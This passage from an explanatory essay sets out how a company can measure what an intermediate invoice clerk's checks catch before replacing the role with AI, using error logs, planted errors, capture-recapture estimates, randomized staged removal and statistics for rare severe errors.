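For a few weeks, the company can ask everyone who handles an invoice to note each query, correction and returned item. An observer should also sit with the clerk for part of that time, since she won't write down every phone call. The cockpit observers in Berman and Dismukes' study are a good model, and they stepped in when they had to. One spoke up when a first officer swapped the digits of a heading and the captain didn't check it. An observer who sees the clerk forward a duplicate invoice should also speak up, and log it as a miss.

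Each log entry should state what was wrong, who noticed, whether looking for it was that person's job, and how they knew. If a clerk knew because she remembered last week's invoice, an AI that replaces her will need access to last week's invoices. The log should also record whether she told the person who made the mistake. Seifert and Hutchins point out that novices learn from being corrected, so her corrections may prevent some of next year's errors, and a short trial without her wouldn't reveal that loss.

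A month is probably too short. If the clerk makes 15 catches in a month, her long-run monthly average could plausibly be from 8 to 25. If she makes 45 in three months, the range narrows to 11 to 20.

The company also needs to know how many of those errors the reviewer would have caught anyway. It can send the reviewer an uncorrected copy of each document that contained an error, with payment blocked. Any error the reviewer misses would escape without the clerk.

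An easier version is to go through the log and judge which other checks could have caught each error. *Quality Control Quantification (QCQ)* did this for 15 common checks at two American radiotherapy clinics, using 292 incidents that could have been serious and a sample of minor ones. Only one check, a physicist's review of the treatment plan, could have detected more than half of the incidents. Seven checks together could have detected 97%, and adding more didn't help. This suggests that some checks were dispensable, but the method measures what checks could catch rather than what busy people actually catch. The incidents also came from voluntary reports, so errors that nobody noticed are missing.

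### Planting errors

A company can measure a clerk's catch rate by planting a known number of errors in the work she checks, a method researchers have used to test auditors. A log of the errors she catches isn't enough, because it doesn't show how many she missed. If she catches 35 of 50 planted errors, her catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 81%. If she catches 140 of 200, the interval is about 63% to 76%. Fifty errors are enough to tell a good check from a poor one, but not to choose between a clerk who catches 70% and an AI that catches 75%.

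The same test can be used to estimate how many real errors remain. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces this idea to work at IBM in 1972. Suppose the clerk also finds 21 real errors in the same invoices. If she catches 70% of real errors too, there were about 30 in total, and about 9 remain.

Planting errors works only if they are as hard to find as real ones, and software engineers have complained that planted errors are much easier to find. The company can make them more realistic by copying errors from its log, customers' complaints and the AI's own output. It should also spread them thinly, since people who find an error on every page will look harder than usual.

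An average catch rate can hide large differences between reviewers. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) gave five physicists 20 radiotherapy plans made by an AI system, five of them based on settings the researchers had deliberately entered wrongly. The physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never flagged a correct one. Four plans had the wrong safety margin around the tumor. The average catch rate for these was 60%, but two physicists missed all four and the other three caught all four. Those three also flagged many correct plans, and one of them flagged 87% of the correct ones. A company should therefore look at each reviewer's results separately and count false alarms as well as catches.

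The measure should also count an error as caught only if somebody stops it. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, a radiation therapist noticed every planted error and said so aloud, but was distracted and approved all the scans anyway.

Planted errors must not reach a customer. Court and colleagues used scans of past patients, so nobody's treatment was at risk. In a live payment system, someone outside the chain should keep the list of planted invoices, and the software should block payment on them.

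Staff should agree to the test, but they don't need to know its details. In *Evaluation of drug administration errors in a teaching hospital*, a pharmacist in Paris watched nurses give drugs. The nurses knew that the pharmacist was evaluating the process to improve it, and each gave written consent and could refuse. A company could similarly announce that it will plant errors over the next three months without saying where. For the consent to be worth much, the company should also promise not to punish anyone for a miss, and tell staff if the results may be used to decide whether to cut a job.

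### Estimating what two checkers both missed

A company can also estimate the number of missed errors without planting any, if two people check the same invoices separately. Suppose A finds 40 errors, B finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. B found half of A's errors, so B probably finds about half of all errors. Since B found 30, there should be about 60:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together they found 50 different errors, so they both missed about 10 others. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) credits this method to the mathematician George Pólya, who described it for proofreaders in 1975.

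The method assumes that checker B is as likely to catch an error that checker A missed as one that A caught. If the same errors are hard for both checkers, the estimate of total errors is too low. Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each checker catches 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual number | 50 | 50 | 100 |
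| Found by A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by B | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by both | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Missed by both | 2 | 32 | 34 |

The formula gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 errors. The checkers found 66 different ones, so the company would believe about 8 remained when there were 34. The estimate also leaves out any errors that neither checker can see.

Briand and colleagues tested this method and more elaborate ones on NASA professionals' inspections of software documents with known defects. The estimates were usually too low, and no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best methods were typically off by 5% to 16%.

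Two other problems push the estimate up. If some of B's 30 "errors" are false alarms, A won't have found them, so they inflate B's count but not the overlap. Takamatsu and colleagues show that when one list is complete and only 82% of the items on the other are real, the estimate is 1.22 times the true number. So the company has to confirm each error before counting it. The estimate is also too high if the two people tend to catch different kinds of error, as junior and senior auditors do. For two reviewers with the same training and job, I would treat the estimate as a minimum.

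### Removing the layer in stages

None of these tests shows how the remaining people will behave once the clerk is gone. The reviewer may check more carefully, or may be too busy to do so.

The company can begin by running the new process beside the old one. Both handle the same invoices, but only the old one's decisions count. This is safe, and efficient because the two processes can be compared on each invoice. But everybody knows the old process is still there to catch mistakes, which may make them less careful with the new one.

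The next step is to actually remove the clerk in randomly chosen departments. If the company picks the departments itself, it will probably start with the best-run ones, and the results will look too good. The company can also switch all departments over in random order, as the Australian children's hospital did with its wards.

If a department adds an AI preparer the same week its clerk leaves, a fall in escaped errors could hide the loss of the clerk's catches. Some departments should therefore get the AI and keep the clerk.

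An auditor who doesn't know which process handled each invoice should then recheck the invoices for missed errors and grade each error by severity. Severity matters because the total number of errors can fall while the number of potentially harmful ones doesn't, as happened at the Australian hospital.

These trials need to be large. In the invoice example, removing the clerk raised escapes from 14 to 20 per 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the company would need about 7,300 invoices with the clerk and 7,300 without. It would need more if it assigned whole departments rather than individual invoices, because invoices in one department share suppliers and a reviewer.

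### Why rare, severe errors need long trials

A trial with no severe errors is only limited evidence that such errors are rare. If n invoices go through without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. At a rate of p, the chance of n clean invoices in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean invoices, the rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

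Suppose the old process lets through one severe error in 10,000 invoices. To show that the new process is no worse, the company would need 30,000 invoices without a severe error, which takes two and a half years at 1,000 a month. A new process exactly as safe as the old one would average three severe errors in that time, so it would have only a 5% chance of passing.

Planting severe errors is much faster. If the company plants 60 and the new process stops them all, its miss rate for such errors is probably no more than 5% (3/60). If one invoice in 2,000 contains a severe error, the formula for escaped errors puts the escape rate at no more than one in 40,000 invoices. This estimate is reliable only if the company knows how often severe errors occur and plants errors that resemble real ones.

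### Cost, observation and changing models

If rechecking an invoice takes five minutes, rechecking the 14,600 invoices in the trial would take about 1,200 hours, which could easily cost more than the clerk. At the same rate, reviewing 200 planted errors would take less than 17 hours, plus the time to prepare them. A company can start with the log and the planted errors, and run a full trial only if the results suggest the layer catches expensive errors.

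People also behave differently when someone is watching. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared open and secret observation at a hospital in Taiwan. Staff cleaned their hands 78% of the time when they knew about the observer and 55% when they didn't. The difference was 30 percentage points for nurses and only 11 for doctors, so open observation also skews comparisons between groups.

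A clerk whose job depends on the log has an even stronger reason to look busy, so someone else should confirm her catches. Secret observers only partly solve this, because staff may recognize them, as the American guidance in *SHEA/IDSA/APIC Practice Recommendation* warns. Planted errors partly avoid that problem because nobody has to stand beside the clerk. Hospitals similarly use actors who pose as patients. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* describes one such test, in which only 5% of clinicians cleaned their hands before an examination.

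The hardest objection to answer is that the AI may change before the trial ends. If the company gets a new model every three months and handles 3,000 invoices in that time, it can't use the 3/n rule to show that any one model's rate of severe errors is below 1 in 1,000. The company can keep the same version throughout the trial, but it may soon replace the model it tested. It can also keep a secret set of planted errors and rerun it after every update, which costs little when the checker is an AI. If people review the AI's output, the company has to retest them too, because a new model may make mistakes they don't recognize.

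### Results that would favor each view

| View | What would support it | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediate staff catch a great many errors | The log contains many informal catches, the reviewer misses most of the uncorrected copies, and escapes rise where the clerk has gone | The reviewer stops nearly all the copies |
| Human layers catch less than their number suggests | Staff stop few planted errors, and escapes barely change where a layer has gone | Escapes rise clearly, even after the remaining staff have had time to adjust |
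| Independence matters more than number | Removing a strong checker who duplicates another does less harm than removing a weaker one who catches different errors | Catch rates alone predict how much harm each removal does |

The last row needs a comparison between two layers. Suppose the company plants 40 errors and has the clerk and two reviewers check all of them separately. The second reviewer catches 24, but the first reviewer also catches 21 of those, so the second adds only 3. The clerk catches 12, of which the first reviewer also catches 4, so she adds 8. If escapes then rise more in departments that lose the clerk than in those that lose the second reviewer, independence matters more than the catch rate.

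The views can also be right about different layers. A company may find that its third sign-off catches almost nothing and that its clerk catches a great deal. Before it sees the results, the company should decide how large a rise in escaped errors would make it keep a layer, because a manager who has already promised the savings will be tempted to explain away a bad result.
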